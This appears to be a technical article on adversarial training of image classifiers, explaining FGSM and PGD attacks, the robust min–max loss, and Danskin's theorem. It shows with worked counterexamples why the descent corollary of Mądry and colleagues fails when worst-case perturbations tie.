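# Danskin's theorem and whether projected-gradient adversarial training follows the robust loss

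## The robust loss and the adversarial training loop

Adversarial training aims to make machine-learning classifiers resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in their inputs. Before each update, the training program searches for a small change to the input that raises the model's loss. It then adjusts the model's parameters using the gradient of the loss at the changed input. People usually justify this update with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization about the slope of a maximum. How far the theorem justifies the update depends on what the method is meant to minimize and how closely the program approximates that objective.

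Adversarial training is a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that look unchanged to a person but make a model fail. The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they changed the pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, it labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Their explanation starts from a linear model, which multiplies each of n input coordinates by a weight and adds the products. If the weights have average size m, an attacker who shifts every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by εmn. The effect grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They argued that neural networks behave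 linearly enough to share the problem.

### The robust loss

A classifier with parameters θ takes an input x and assigns a probability to each class. Its loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label y. The common choice is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to y. The goal of ordinary training is to find the θ with the lowest average loss on the training examples, and this average does not include the loss on other inputs close to them.

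Including those neighbours requires first deciding which changes to allow. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) attaches to each example a set S of allowed perturbations δ. The standard set is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which contains every δ whose coordinates lie between −ε and ε. An attacker may therefore change every pixel at once, but none by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radius is 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each may move by up to eight levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, so the attacker controls 3,072 numbers. The ball only roughly captures which images look the same to a person, and Mądry and colleagues leave better notions of similarity to later work.

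For one example, write g(θ, δ) = L(θ, x + δ, y) for the loss at the perturbed input. The robust loss is the highest value that any allowed perturbation can produce:

φ(θ) = max over δ in S of g(θ, δ)

With many examples, φ(θ) is the average of these maxima, and adversarial training aims at

min over θ of φ(θ) = min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The search for the worst δ at fixed θ is the inner maximization. A low value of φ would be useful because it covers every attack within S, including those not yet invented. If the cross-entropy at an example stays below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for every allowed δ, the model always gives the correct label a probability above one half, so no allowed perturbation can change its answer.

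### Who moves first

The maximum is inside the minimum, and this order matters because the adversary picks δ after the learner commits to θ, with full knowledge of θ. As the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* puts it, the adversary "gets to 'move' second". Economists call this a Stackelberg game, with the learner as leader and the adversary as follower.

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, illustrate the effect of the order of play with f(x, y) = sin(x + y), where one player picks x to make f small and the other picks y to make it large. The second player can always get their best outcome, which is 1 if x is chosen first and −1 if y is chosen first. The game has no Nash equilibrium, the solution concept suited to simultaneous moves, because at every pair (x, y) at least one player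 would gain by changing their choice. A solution to the leader–follower game, by contrast, always exists when f is continuous and both players choose from closed and bounded sets, although finding it is NP-hard in general. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) models adversarial training of classifiers as a leader–follower game and proves that an equilibrium exists and that the leader's parameters solve the adversarial training problem. *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems* (2024) instead makes the adversary the leader, which describes a different problem from the min–max objective above.

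A leader who wants to improve θ by small steps needs the slope of the loss with the follower's answer taken into account. Call that answer δ(θ). The leader faces the loss g(θ, δ(θ)), in which θ appears twice, and where the answer varies smoothly the chain rule gives two terms:

d/dθ g(θ, δ(θ)) = ∂g/∂θ + (∂g/∂δ) · (dδ/dθ)

In *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021) call the first the "leader" term and the second the "leader-follower interaction". Standard adversarial training uses only the first. Zuo and colleagues compute both by differentiating through the steps of the attack, but they aim to improve accuracy on ordinary text rather than robustness.

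Leaving out the interaction term is harmless at an exact maximum in the interior of S. The term is zero there because the loss is flat in δ, so a small shift in the perturbation changes nothing to first order. Danskin's theorem gives the general conditions. At a perturbation that is not a maximum, ∂g/∂δ need not be zero. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed a related difficulty with their attack, which uses only the signs of the gradient. The derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so training on the attack does not let the model "anticipate how the adversary will react to changes in the parameters". The perturbation stays the same as θ changes a little, then jumps when some coordinate of the gradient changes sign. They also tried smoother attacks that do allow for the reaction, but these helped the model less, possibly, they thought, because they were easier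 to resist.

### The attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) by treating the loss as linear in the input. Under that assumption the best perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball moves every coordinate as far as it can go in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This takes a single gradient computation. The answer is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier, but for a neural network it is a guess based on the slope at one point. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was designed for speed.

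The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

δₖ₊₁ = Π( δₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δₖ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection to the nearest point of S, which for the ℓ∞ ball means clipping each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε. The method is called projected gradient descent even though it takes steps that increase the loss. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course at EPFL, calls the name incorrect and says that practitioners prefer the sign of the gradient to the gradient itself. Mądry and colleagues explain that using the sign makes the step size easier to choose. Attack code also has to keep the perturbed pixels within the valid range of 0 to 255, which the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) covers.

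An invented image of two pixels shows the mechanics. Measure δ in pixel levels, so that ε = 8, and let α = 2. Suppose that at the current parameters the loss is

g(θ, δ) = 1 + 0.02δ₁ + 0.01δ₂ − 0.005δ₁δ₂,

with gradient (0.02 − 0.005δ₂, 0.01 − 0.005δ₁). Let the attack stand at δ = (7, −3), where the loss is 1.215. The gradient there is (0.035, −0.025) and its signs are (+1, −1), so a step of size 2 leads to (9, −5). The first coordinate has left the allowed range. Projection pulls it back to 8, and the new perturbation is (8, −5), with a loss of 1.31. Two more steps bring the attack to (8, −8) and a loss of 1.40.

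That is the true maximum. The loss is linear in each coordinate separately, so its highest value lies at a corner of the square, and the four corners have losses of 1.40, 1.24, 0.92 and 0.44. If the same attack starts from (−7, 3), it passes through (−5, 5) and (−7, 7) to (−8, 8), where it stays, with a loss of 1.24. At the clean image both slopes are positive, so FGSM jumps straight to (8, 8), where the loss is 0.92, below the clean image's loss of 1. Checking every corner is easy with two pixels, but with 3,072 coordinates there are 2³⁰⁷² corners, and for a real network the maximum need not lie at a corner.

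### The loop

Put together, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. For each example (x, y), draw a random starting perturbation δ₀ from S.
3. With θ fixed, take K steps of the PGD attack and keep the last perturbation, δ̂.
4. Compute the parameter gradient ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ̂, y), with δ̂ held constant, and average it over the batch.
5. Move θ a small distance against that average, and start again with a new batch.

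Step 5 is the outer step. Step 4 drops the interaction term by holding δ̂ constant. In the tutorial's code, one command detaches δ̂ from the computation that produced it, and the program then treats the perturbed image like any other training image.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set K = 7, α = 2 and ε = 8 in pixel levels. Seven steps of 2 cover at most 14 levels, slightly less than the ball's full width of 16. Each attack step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so an update takes about eight such passes, compared with one in ordinary training. They run the attack once per example and see no benefit in restarts, since the example gets a new random start the next time it comes up. According to the tutorial, the random start also matters because a network always attacked from the same point can learn a loss surface that is shallow at that point but steep nearby.

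The loop works, as measured by error under a PGD attack. The tutorial trains a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. After ordinary training, the network misclassifies about 1% of clean test images and 71% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. Adversarial training reduces the error under attack to 2.8%.

### Two separate questions

Even if the attack always finds an exact worst-case perturbation, we still need to prove that the loop lowers the robust loss φ. Each step goes against the gradient at that one perturbation, but φ is a maximum over all perturbations and may have several maximizers. More realistically, the attack stops short of the maximum. The gradient is then taken at a perturbation that does not determine φ, so an argument about maximizers does not apply.

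The literature often moves from exact to inexact inner maximization within a few lines. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) equates the gradient of the robust loss with the gradient at the inner maximizer, then concedes that Danskin's theorem "does not strictly apply" to an inexact search and appeals to good results in practice. Mądry and colleagues make a similar concession and rely on their experiments. The inexactness matters because a valid subgradient of the robust loss (a generalized gradient for functions with kinks) requires at least one optimal inner solution, as *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains, and a non-optimal one can yield a gradient of zero, which stalls training.

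### Attack losses are lower bounds

Good results in practice usually means a training curve that falls, and that curve needs careful reading. Every perturbation that an attack finds lies in S, so its loss can never exceed the maximum over S. The shortfall is the inner gap ν:

g(θ, δ̂) = φ(θ) − ν, with ν ≥ 0

For the two-pixel image, the gap is 0 after the first PGD run, 0.16 after the second and 0.48 after FGSM. A training curve plots φ − ν, so it can fall because φ falls or because ν grows. Suppose an update lowers the loss at (−8, 8) from 1.24 to 1.10 and raises it at (8, −8) from 1.40 to 1.50. If the attack ends at (−8, 8) both before and after the update, the plotted loss falls by 0.14 even though the robust loss rises by 0.10.

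Mądry and colleagues observe a steady decrease in the loss on attacked training examples and take this as a sign that they are solving the original min–max problem and "producing an increasingly robust classifier". The decrease supports that conclusion only if the gap between this loss and the robust loss stays small throughout training, for which they offer separate evidence from attacks with many random restarts.

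For accuracy the bound is reversed, so the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under one attack is an upper bound on the share it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues for their wider network, all at ε = 8, show how loose this bound can be.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD, 7 steps | Under PGD, 20 steps |
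|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network would have seemed almost immune if tested only with the attack used in its training. The PGD-trained network is far more robust, but it also loses about four points of accuracy when the attack goes from seven steps to twenty, and 45.8% is again only an upper limit on its robust accuracy. Stronger attacks can lower that limit, but a lower bound requires a different method, such as the convex relaxations that the tutorial describes. These replace the inner maximization with an easier problem whose optimal value is provably at least as high as the true worst-case loss.

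## Danskin's theorem and the error in its best-known application

Danskin's theorem relates the slope of the robust loss φ, which is the maximum of the loss g over perturbations, to the slopes of g at fixed perturbations. Mądry and colleagues derive from it the corollary that the negative gradient of g at any maximizer, if nonzero, is a descent direction for φ. The theorem is correct, but the corollary is false. In proving it, they treat a one-sided derivative as two-sided.

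### The theorem

A maximum of smooth functions can have kinks. The larger of θ and −θ is |θ|, which turns sharply at zero and has no single slope there. It does have a slope in each direction, and the theorem concerns these one-sided slopes. The directional derivative of φ at θ in the direction h is

φ′(θ; h) = limit of [φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)] / t as t shrinks to 0 through positive values.

If this number is negative, h is a descent direction, and if it is positive, every sufficiently small step along h increases φ. For example, the directional derivative of |θ| at zero is 1 both to the right and to the left, because the function increases in both directions.

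The theorem requires S to be compact, which for a set of perturbations means closed and bounded, as the ℓ∞ ball is. The loss g must be continuous and, for each fixed δ, differentiable in θ. Its gradient with respect to θ, written ∇g, must vary continuously with θ and δ together. (Mądry and colleagues leave out the continuity of g itself. Cevher includes it, and rightly, because a loss that jumps as δ varies may have no maximum.) Write S*(θ) for the set of all maximizers at θ. Then φ has a directional derivative in every direction, and

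φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in S*(θ) of h · ∇g(θ, δ).

The inner product h · ∇g(θ, δ) is the rate at which the loss at a fixed perturbation δ changes as θ moves along h. The rate for φ is the rate of whichever perturbation, among those that maximize the loss at θ, has the fastest-rising loss (or the slowest-falling, if all fall).

When δ* is the only maximizer, there is only one rate to consider, so φ is differentiable at θ and ∇φ(θ) = ∇g(θ, δ*). The outer step is then ordinary gradient descent on the robust loss. The equation in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* assumes that there is always exactly one maximizer.

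John Danskin published the theorem in 1966 and, in 1967, a monograph on max–min problems and their application to allocating weapons.

### Why the formula holds

The proof compares φ with the loss at one fixed perturbation, first from below and then from above. Let δ* be any maximizer at θ. After a move to θ + th it may no longer be the worst perturbation, so φ(θ + th) ≥ g(θ + th, δ*). At θ itself the two are equal. Therefore

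[φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)] / t ≥ [g(θ + th, δ*) − g(θ, δ*)] / t,

and the right-hand side tends to h · ∇g(θ, δ*) as t shrinks. Since this holds for every maximizer, φ rises at least as fast as the formula gives.

For the bound from above, let δₜ be a worst perturbation at the new parameters. It need not have been the worst at the old ones, so φ(θ) ≥ g(θ, δₜ) and

φ(θ + th) − φ(θ) ≤ g(θ + th, δₜ) − g(θ, δₜ).

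By the mean value theorem, the right-hand side is t times h · ∇g, evaluated at δₜ and at some parameters between θ and θ + th. Because S is compact, the perturbations δₜ accumulate at some point of S as t shrinks, and because g is continuous, that point is a maximizer at θ. Since ∇g is also continuous, the slope along h approaches the slope at that maximizer, which cannot exceed the highest slope among the maximizers in S*(θ). The two bounds therefore agree.

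### Why the maximizer's own movement drops out

The proof never differentiates the maximizer δ(θ), even though the worst perturbation usually shifts as the parameters change. The term (∂g/∂δ) · (dδ/dθ) accounts for that shift, and it is zero at a maximum inside S because ∂g/∂δ is zero there.

On the boundary of S, the loss need not be flat in δ. When S is an ℓ∞ ball, for example, a coordinate of δ may be at its upper limit ε. If the loss still rises with that coordinate, it also does so after a small enough change in θ, so the coordinate stays at ε and its rate of movement is zero. If the loss is flat in that coordinate, the coordinate may move, but the slope is zero. In both cases the product of slope and rate of movement is zero, so the movement has no first-order effect on the loss.

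In the two-pixel image, the worst perturbation is on the boundary, at the corner (8, −8), where the loss has slopes of 0.06 and −0.03. Both slopes point out of the square, and a small change in the parameters doesn't change their signs, so the maximizer stays in the corner. For a ball with a curved boundary, such as the set of perturbations up to a given Euclidean length, the gradient at a maximum is perpendicular to the boundary and the maximizer moves along the boundary, so the inner product of the gradient and the maximizer's movement is again zero.

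A loss with one parameter and one perturbation coordinate covers both cases:

g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, with δ in [−1, 1].

For θ between −1 and 1, the maximizer is δ = θ, inside the interval, and φ(θ) = θ²/2. The slope of φ is θ, which equals ∂g/∂θ = δ. The maximizer moves at rate 1, but ∂g/∂δ = θ − δ is zero. For θ above 1, the maximizer stays at δ = 1 and φ(θ) = θ − ½, whose slope of 1 again equals δ. Here ∂g/∂δ = θ − 1 is positive, but the maximizer doesn't move. At θ = 1, dδ/dθ does not exist because the maximizer's rate of change drops from 1 to 0. The theorem still applies, and φ has slope 1 from both sides.

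Mądry and colleagues overstate the match between φ and g(θ, δ*) when they give the intuition that the two are locally the same function, so that the gradients must agree. At θ = ½ the maximizer is δ = ½, and the loss at that fixed perturbation is θ/2 − 1/8. This loss has the same value and slope as φ at θ = ½, but it lies below φ by (θ − ½)²/2 at other nearby values of θ.

Economists call this kind of result an envelope theorem because the graph of φ lies along the top of the graphs of g for each fixed δ. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020), a paper on image generators, extends a version by Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal from one parameter between 0 and 1 to any number of parameters. In that version, if both gradients exist, they are equal. Danskin's assumptions do not guarantee that φ has a gradient, so in general his theorem gives only directional derivatives.

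If both gradients exist, they are equal. The difference φ(θ′) − g(θ′, δ*) is never negative and equals zero at θ′ = θ, so θ minimizes the difference, and the gradient of the difference there must be zero. By the same argument, if g has different gradients with respect to θ at two maximizers, φ cannot have a gradient at θ, because it would have to equal both.

### The convex version

The textbook form of the theorem, due to Dimitri Bertsekas, assumes that g is convex in θ for every δ. Then φ is convex too, and at a kink one can replace the missing gradient with subgradients. A vector v is a subgradient of φ at θ if

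φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) + v · (θ′ − θ) for every θ′.

When g is also differentiable in θ, the subgradients are all the weighted averages of the gradients at the maximizers, a set called their convex hull. For |θ| at zero, the gradients at the maximizers range from −1 to 1, and every number in that range is a subgradient. In his 1971 doctoral thesis, Bertsekas had already proved a more general form that does not require g to be differentiable.

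When the loss is convex, one maximizer is enough to compute a subgradient. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the theorem this way in the problem of fitting a Gaussian distribution against an adversary. Its loss is not convex in the distribution's mean and covariance, so the paper first rewrites the loss in other parameters.

A step against a subgradient v of φ at θ can still raise φ. But if θ° is a minimizer and φ(θ) is above its minimum, a small enough step along −v brings the parameters closer to θ°, because the definition of a subgradient gives v · (θ − θ°) ≥ φ(θ) − φ(θ°) > 0. This guarantee depends on convexity, and as Cevher notes, the loss in adversarial training is generally not convex in the parameters.

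### The corollary, line by line

Mądry and colleagues claim in Corollary A.2 (the number differs between versions of their paper) that if δ̄ is a maximizer for one training example at parameters θ, and ∇g(θ, δ̄) is not zero, then −∇g(θ, δ̄) is a descent direction for φ. In the notation used here, their proof is as follows.

1. Take the direction h = ∇g(θ, δ̄).
2. By Danskin's theorem, φ′(θ; h) is the maximum of h · ∇g(θ, δ) over all maximizers δ.
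3. Since δ̄ is one of them, that maximum is at least h · h, the squared length of the gradient.
4. If the gradient is not zero, then φ′(θ; h) > 0.
5. Therefore the gradient gives a descent direction.

The proof is correct through line 4 and shows that φ rises along +∇g, but training moves the parameters along −∇g. For a differentiable function, the slope along −h is minus the slope along h, so a function that rises in one direction falls in the opposite one. This relation fails at a kink. For example, |θ| rises in both directions from zero. Line 5 relies on the relation even when there are several maximizers, where it can fail. That is the only case in which the corollary adds anything to the theorem, because φ is differentiable when there is a single maximizer.

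Applying the theorem to the direction of training gives

φ′(θ; −h) = max over δ in S*(θ) of [−h · ∇g(θ, δ)] = − min over δ in S*(θ) of [h · ∇g(θ, δ)].

For −h to be a descent direction, φ′(θ; −h) must be negative, so the smallest of the inner products must be positive. The proof shows only that the largest is positive. Repeating its argument with −h gives only the lower bound φ′(θ; −h) ≥ −h · h, but descent requires an upper bound below zero.

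The correct condition follows from the formula. The theorem guarantees that −∇g(θ, δ̄) is a descent direction if

∇g(θ, δ̄) · ∇g(θ, δ) > 0 for every maximizer δ.

Geometrically, the gradient at the chosen maximizer must make an angle of less than 90° with the gradient at every other maximizer. If any inner product is negative, every sufficiently small step raises φ. If the smallest inner product is zero, the first-order slope is zero and the theorem does not determine whether the step lowers φ. A unique maximizer with a non-zero gradient always meets the condition, and tied maximizers also meet it when their gradients point in similar directions.

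The same proof works when the inner problem is a minimization. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) studies such a problem, in which an attacker changes both an input and a model's parameters to lower the attacker's own loss. The directional derivative is then the minimum of the slopes over all minimizers. Along −∇g at one minimizer, that minimum is at most minus the squared length of the gradient, so the step points downhill. Lowering one function that attains the minimum is enough to lower the minimum, whereas lowering a maximum requires lowering every function that attains it.

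Mądry and colleagues warn that the theorem's assumptions fail in practice because the attack finds only approximate maximizers and their networks contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and have a kink at zero. But they treat the descent claim as part of Danskin's theorem for "continuously differentiable functions". The error in line 5 remains even when g is smooth and the attack is exact, because ties between maximizers put kinks in φ.

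Their answer to the ReLU problem is also weaker than it looks. They argue that training will never meet the points where the gradient jumps, because those points have measure zero. That is reasonable for points drawn at random, but a maximizer is not chosen at random. A ReLU network is linear on each of many small regions of input space, and within one region the cross-entropy is convex in δ. A convex function on a region with flat sides has a maximum at a vertex, so an exact worst case can always be found either at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball or on a border between regions, where the loss may have a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* therefore uses a more general theorem that covers losses not differentiable in θ and provides subgradients rather than descent directions.

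### The refutation

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues published the refutation in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (ICLR 2023). They give a counterexample in which a gradient-descent step computed at an optimal adversarial example increases the robust loss at any learning rate. They also propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which looks for a better step by combining the gradients at several adversarial examples. Co-author Cevher explains in the slides *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning* that the gradient at a unique maximizer is the gradient of φ, but that with several maximizers the step "could be ascent direction".

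In his EPFL lecture, Cevher gives the counterexample g(θ, δ) = θδ with δ in [−1, 1], for which φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 the loss is zero for every δ, so every δ is a maximizer. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1. Because this is nonzero, the corollary implies that −1 is a descent direction, but |θ| increases as θ moves away from zero in either direction.

This example disproves the corollary as written, but it is a weak case against adversarial training because θ = 0 already minimizes φ, so no algorithm could have done better. One could try to rescue the corollary by excluding minima, so a stronger counterexample needs a point where some direction lowers φ but a step against the gradient at a maximizer raises it.

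### An example where descent is possible

Two parameters are enough. Let

g(θ, δ) = θ₁ + 2δθ₂, with δ in [−1, 1].

The loss is smooth in every variable, and S is compact, so all the theorem's assumptions hold. The worst δ is 1 when θ₂ is positive and −1 when θ₂ is negative, which gives

φ(θ) = θ₁ + 2|θ₂|.

The gradient with respect to the parameters is ∇g = (1, 2δ). At any point with θ₂ = 0, the loss equals θ₁ for every δ, so every perturbation maximizes it.

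Suppose the attack returns δ = 1. The gradient there is (1, 2), and an outer step with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η(1, 2), to (θ₁ − η, −2η). The robust loss becomes

φ = (θ₁ − η) + 2 · 2η = θ₁ + 3η.

φ has risen by 3η for every η > 0, so a smaller learning rate shrinks the increase but never makes φ fall. Yet φ has descent directions at this point. For example, the step −η(1, 0) leaves θ₂ at zero and lowers φ by η.

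We can check both slopes in the corollary's proof here. Along h = (1, 2), the derivative of φ is 1 + 4 = 5, which is the squared length of the gradient, as the proof requires. Along −h it is −1 + 4 = 3, so the robust loss rises in both directions.

The step lowers the loss at δ = 1, the perturbation that the attack found, from θ₁ to θ₁ − 5η. The loss at δ = −1, which was tied with it before the step, rises to θ₁ + 3η and becomes the new maximum. A training program that measured progress on the old perturbation would record an improvement. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which applies the corrected method to language tasks, describes this failure, in which the new worst-case example, at the updated parameters, can have a higher loss than the old one had before the update.

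How much φ changes depends on which of the tied perturbations the attack returns.

| Perturbation returned | Step | Change in loss at that perturbation | Change in robust loss φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 1 | −η(1, 2) | −5η | +3η |
| δ = ½ | −η(1, 1) | −2η | +η |
| δ = ¼ | −η(1, ½) | −1.25η | 0 |
| δ = 0 | −η(1, 0) | −η | −η |

In general, the step changes φ by (4|δ| − 1)η, so it lowers the robust loss only when |δ| is below ¼. At θ₂ = 0 the loss is flat in δ, so a PGD attack has no gradient to follow and returns its random starting point. If that point is drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], the step raises φ with probability ¾. The row with the largest fall in the second-last column also has the largest rise in the last column.

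Ties do less damage when the gradients at the tied perturbations differ in only a small part. Suppose we replace the 2 in the loss by a positive number c, which gives g = θ₁ + cδθ₂. The gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 are then (1, c) and (1, −c), and their inner product is 1 − c². The step taken at δ = 1 changes φ by (c² − 1)η. With c = ½, the step lowers φ by ¾η even though infinitely many perturbations are tied.

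Averaging over a batch can reduce c in this way. The theorem covers a batch if one treats the perturbations of all its examples as one long perturbation and g as the examples' average loss. Suppose one example has the loss θ₁ + 2δθ₂ and three others have the loss θ₁. Their average is θ₁ + ½δθ₂, so the step taken at δ = 1 is now −η(1, ½), and it lowers the robust loss of the batch by ¾η. The first example's worst-case loss stays the same, while the loss of each of the other three falls by η.

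A rise in φ after one step also does not mean that training fails. After the step at δ = 1, the parameters are (θ₁ − η, −2η) and the maximizer is unique, δ = −1, with gradient (1, −2). The next outer step moves the parameters to (θ₁ − 2η, 0) and lowers φ by 5η. Over the two steps φ falls by 2η, the same as after two steps along −(1, 0). The recovery is possible here because φ is convex and the second step exactly undoes the first one's error in θ₂. Danskin's theorem does not guarantee such a recovery for a neural network.

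## How much tied worst cases matter in training

For the loss g = θ₁ + 2δθ₂, an outer step can raise the robust loss φ = θ₁ + 2|θ₂| when the parameters lie on the line θ₂ = 0, where all perturbations tie. A randomly chosen point has probability zero of lying on a given line. So although the corollary is false, the error may not affect real training, since a run may never reach an exact tie.

### Near-ties

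Even without an exact tie, the step can raise φ if it is long enough. Let θ₂ = t for some small t > 0. The only maximizer is now δ = 1, so φ has gradient (1, 2) and −(1, 2) is a descent direction. An outer step with learning rate η moves the parameters to (θ₁ − η, t − 2η). If η is at most t/2, θ₂ does not change sign and φ falls by 5η. A longer step crosses the line θ₂ = 0, δ = −1 becomes the worst perturbation, and φ changes by 3η − 4t, which is positive whenever η exceeds 4t/3. For example, with t = 0.01 and η = 0.1, φ rises by 0.26.

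The same reasoning applies to any two perturbations. Suppose the maximizer has parameter gradient a, and a second perturbation has gradient b and a loss lower by Δ. To first order, a step of −ηa changes the second perturbation's loss by −η(a · b). If a · b is negative, this loss rises, and it exceeds the old maximum when Δ < η|a · b|. A smaller learning rate narrows this range of Δ but does not eliminate it. In the example, a · b = −3 and Δ = 4t, which again gives the condition η > 4t/3.

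Training also brings the parameters into this range by itself. Each step moves θ₂ by 2η toward zero, until θ₂ alternates between r and r − 2η for some r between 0 and 2η. If r is between 0.75η and 1.25η, φ falls at every step; otherwise, every second step raises φ.

For a smooth function, a small enough learning rate prevents such rises. If the gradient never changes by more than L times the distance moved, every gradient step with η below 2/L lowers the function, unless the gradient is already zero. No such L exists for φ, because its gradient jumps from (1, 2) to (1, −2) across the line θ₂ = 0, no matter how short the step across it is.

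### Why training approaches ties

Minimizing a maximum tends to produce ties, because lowering the highest loss eventually brings it level with another. At a minimum of φ, the slope is not negative in any direction, so by Danskin's theorem, if there is only one maximizer, its gradient must be zero. A minimum where every maximizer has a nonzero gradient must therefore have at least two maximizers.

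A linear classifier shows how this happens with real features. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w · x, where w is a vector of weights. The logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−y w · x)) falls as the margin y w · x grows. A perturbation δ changes the margin by the sum of the terms y wⱼδⱼ. In the ℓ∞ ball the attacker can set each coordinate separately, and the lowest possible value of each term is −ε|wⱼ|, reached at δⱼ = −εy sign(wⱼ). Adding these terms gives −ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. The robust loss for one example is therefore

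φ(w) = ln(1 + exp(−y w · x + ε‖w‖₁)).

Feng and Paudice (2026) start their analysis of gradient descent in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* from the same formula. The ℓ1 norm has a kink wherever a weight is zero. There, the attacker gains nothing by changing the corresponding feature, so every δⱼ between −ε and ε gives the same loss.

Whether training pushes a weight to zero depends on the size of its feature. The exponent changes at the rate ε − yxⱼ as wⱼ rises from zero, and at the rate ε + yxⱼ as it falls. Both rates are positive when |xⱼ| is below ε, so any nonzero weight on that feature raises the robust loss. With many examples, the same holds if the average of yxⱼ, with each example weighted by its share of the gradient, lies between −ε and ε. The best weight is therefore zero for a feature that the attacker can cancel on average. The lasso, a regression method, uses the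 same ℓ₁ norm to set weights to exactly zero.

A two-example dataset from Feng and Paudice illustrates the effect. Both examples have label 1, their features are (½, ¼) and (½, ½), and ε is ¼. Ordinary logistic regression turns the weights toward the direction (2, 1), which has the widest margin. In adversarial training, the attacker can reduce the second feature of the first example to zero, and the weights turn toward (1, 0), where the robust loss has a kink in the second weight. They turn very slowly: after t steps their distance from that direction is about ln ln t / ln t, which is still 0.19 after a million steps. The second weight keeps growing, but more slowly than the first, so the direction of the weights approaches the tie without reaching it.

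When a weight is exactly zero, the choice among tied perturbations depends on the attack's code. FGSM uses the sign of the input gradient, and most software returns 0 as the sign of 0, so FGSM leaves that feature unchanged. A PGD attack keeps the feature's random starting value, as in the example. The parameter gradient then includes a random term that moves the weight away from zero, where it should stay.

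Such pushes do little harm early in training. The gradients at the tied perturbations have the same components for all the other weights, and the step lowers φ as long as this common part is longer than the part on which they differ. Near a minimum the common part shrinks, but the disagreement at the kink may not, so ties should matter most late in training. Deep networks have no formula as simple as the one with ε‖w‖₁, so the linear case shows how training can produce ties but not how often they occur on CIFAR-10.

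### Rising steps that still converge

A better defence of adversarial training concedes that some steps raise φ and argues that training converges anyway. In the example, the recovery from a rising step repeats. If training starts at θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 and the attack returns δ = 1 at every tie, φ takes the values

0, 3η, −2η, η, −4η, −η, −6η.

Every second step raises φ, but the trend is downward.

Subgradient methods behave in this way, and for a convex loss they need only the gradient at any one maximizer. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023), which trains groups of cooperating agents, uses this property to justify its updates and does not claim descent. Cevher's lecture also presents the adversarial training loop as stochastic subgradient descent.

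Neural networks need a version without convexity. Suppose that for each fixed perturbation the parameter gradient of g changes by at most ρ times the distance moved. Then g + (ρ/2)|θ|² is convex in θ for each δ, because the added quadratic outweighs any downward curvature. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so φ + (ρ/2)|θ|² is convex too. Functions with this property are called ρ-weakly convex. If v is the gradient of g at any maximizer, then

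φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) + v · (θ′ − θ) − (ρ/2)|θ′ − θ|² for every θ′.

This is the subgradient inequality with a quadratic allowance, and it needs only one maximizer.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges at the rate O(k^-1/4) on weakly convex functions*, prove a guarantee for such functions. Because φ itself can rise, they measure progress with a smoothed version of it called the Moreau envelope:

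E(θ) = min over u of [ φ(u) + ρ|u − θ|² ].

The envelope at θ is the minimum, over all points u, of φ(u) plus ρ times the squared distance from θ to u. It has a gradient everywhere, including at the kinks of φ. If that gradient is small, θ is close to a nearly stationary point of φ, meaning one where φ has a small subgradient.

In the example, the envelope E falls even on the step that raises φ. A convex function is ρ-weakly convex for every positive ρ, so we can take ρ = 1. Near the line θ₂ = 0, E is θ₁ + θ₂² − ¼. With η = 0.1, the first step raises φ by 0.3 and lowers E by 0.06. The second step lowers φ by 0.5 and E by 0.14. Both fall by 0.2 over the two steps.

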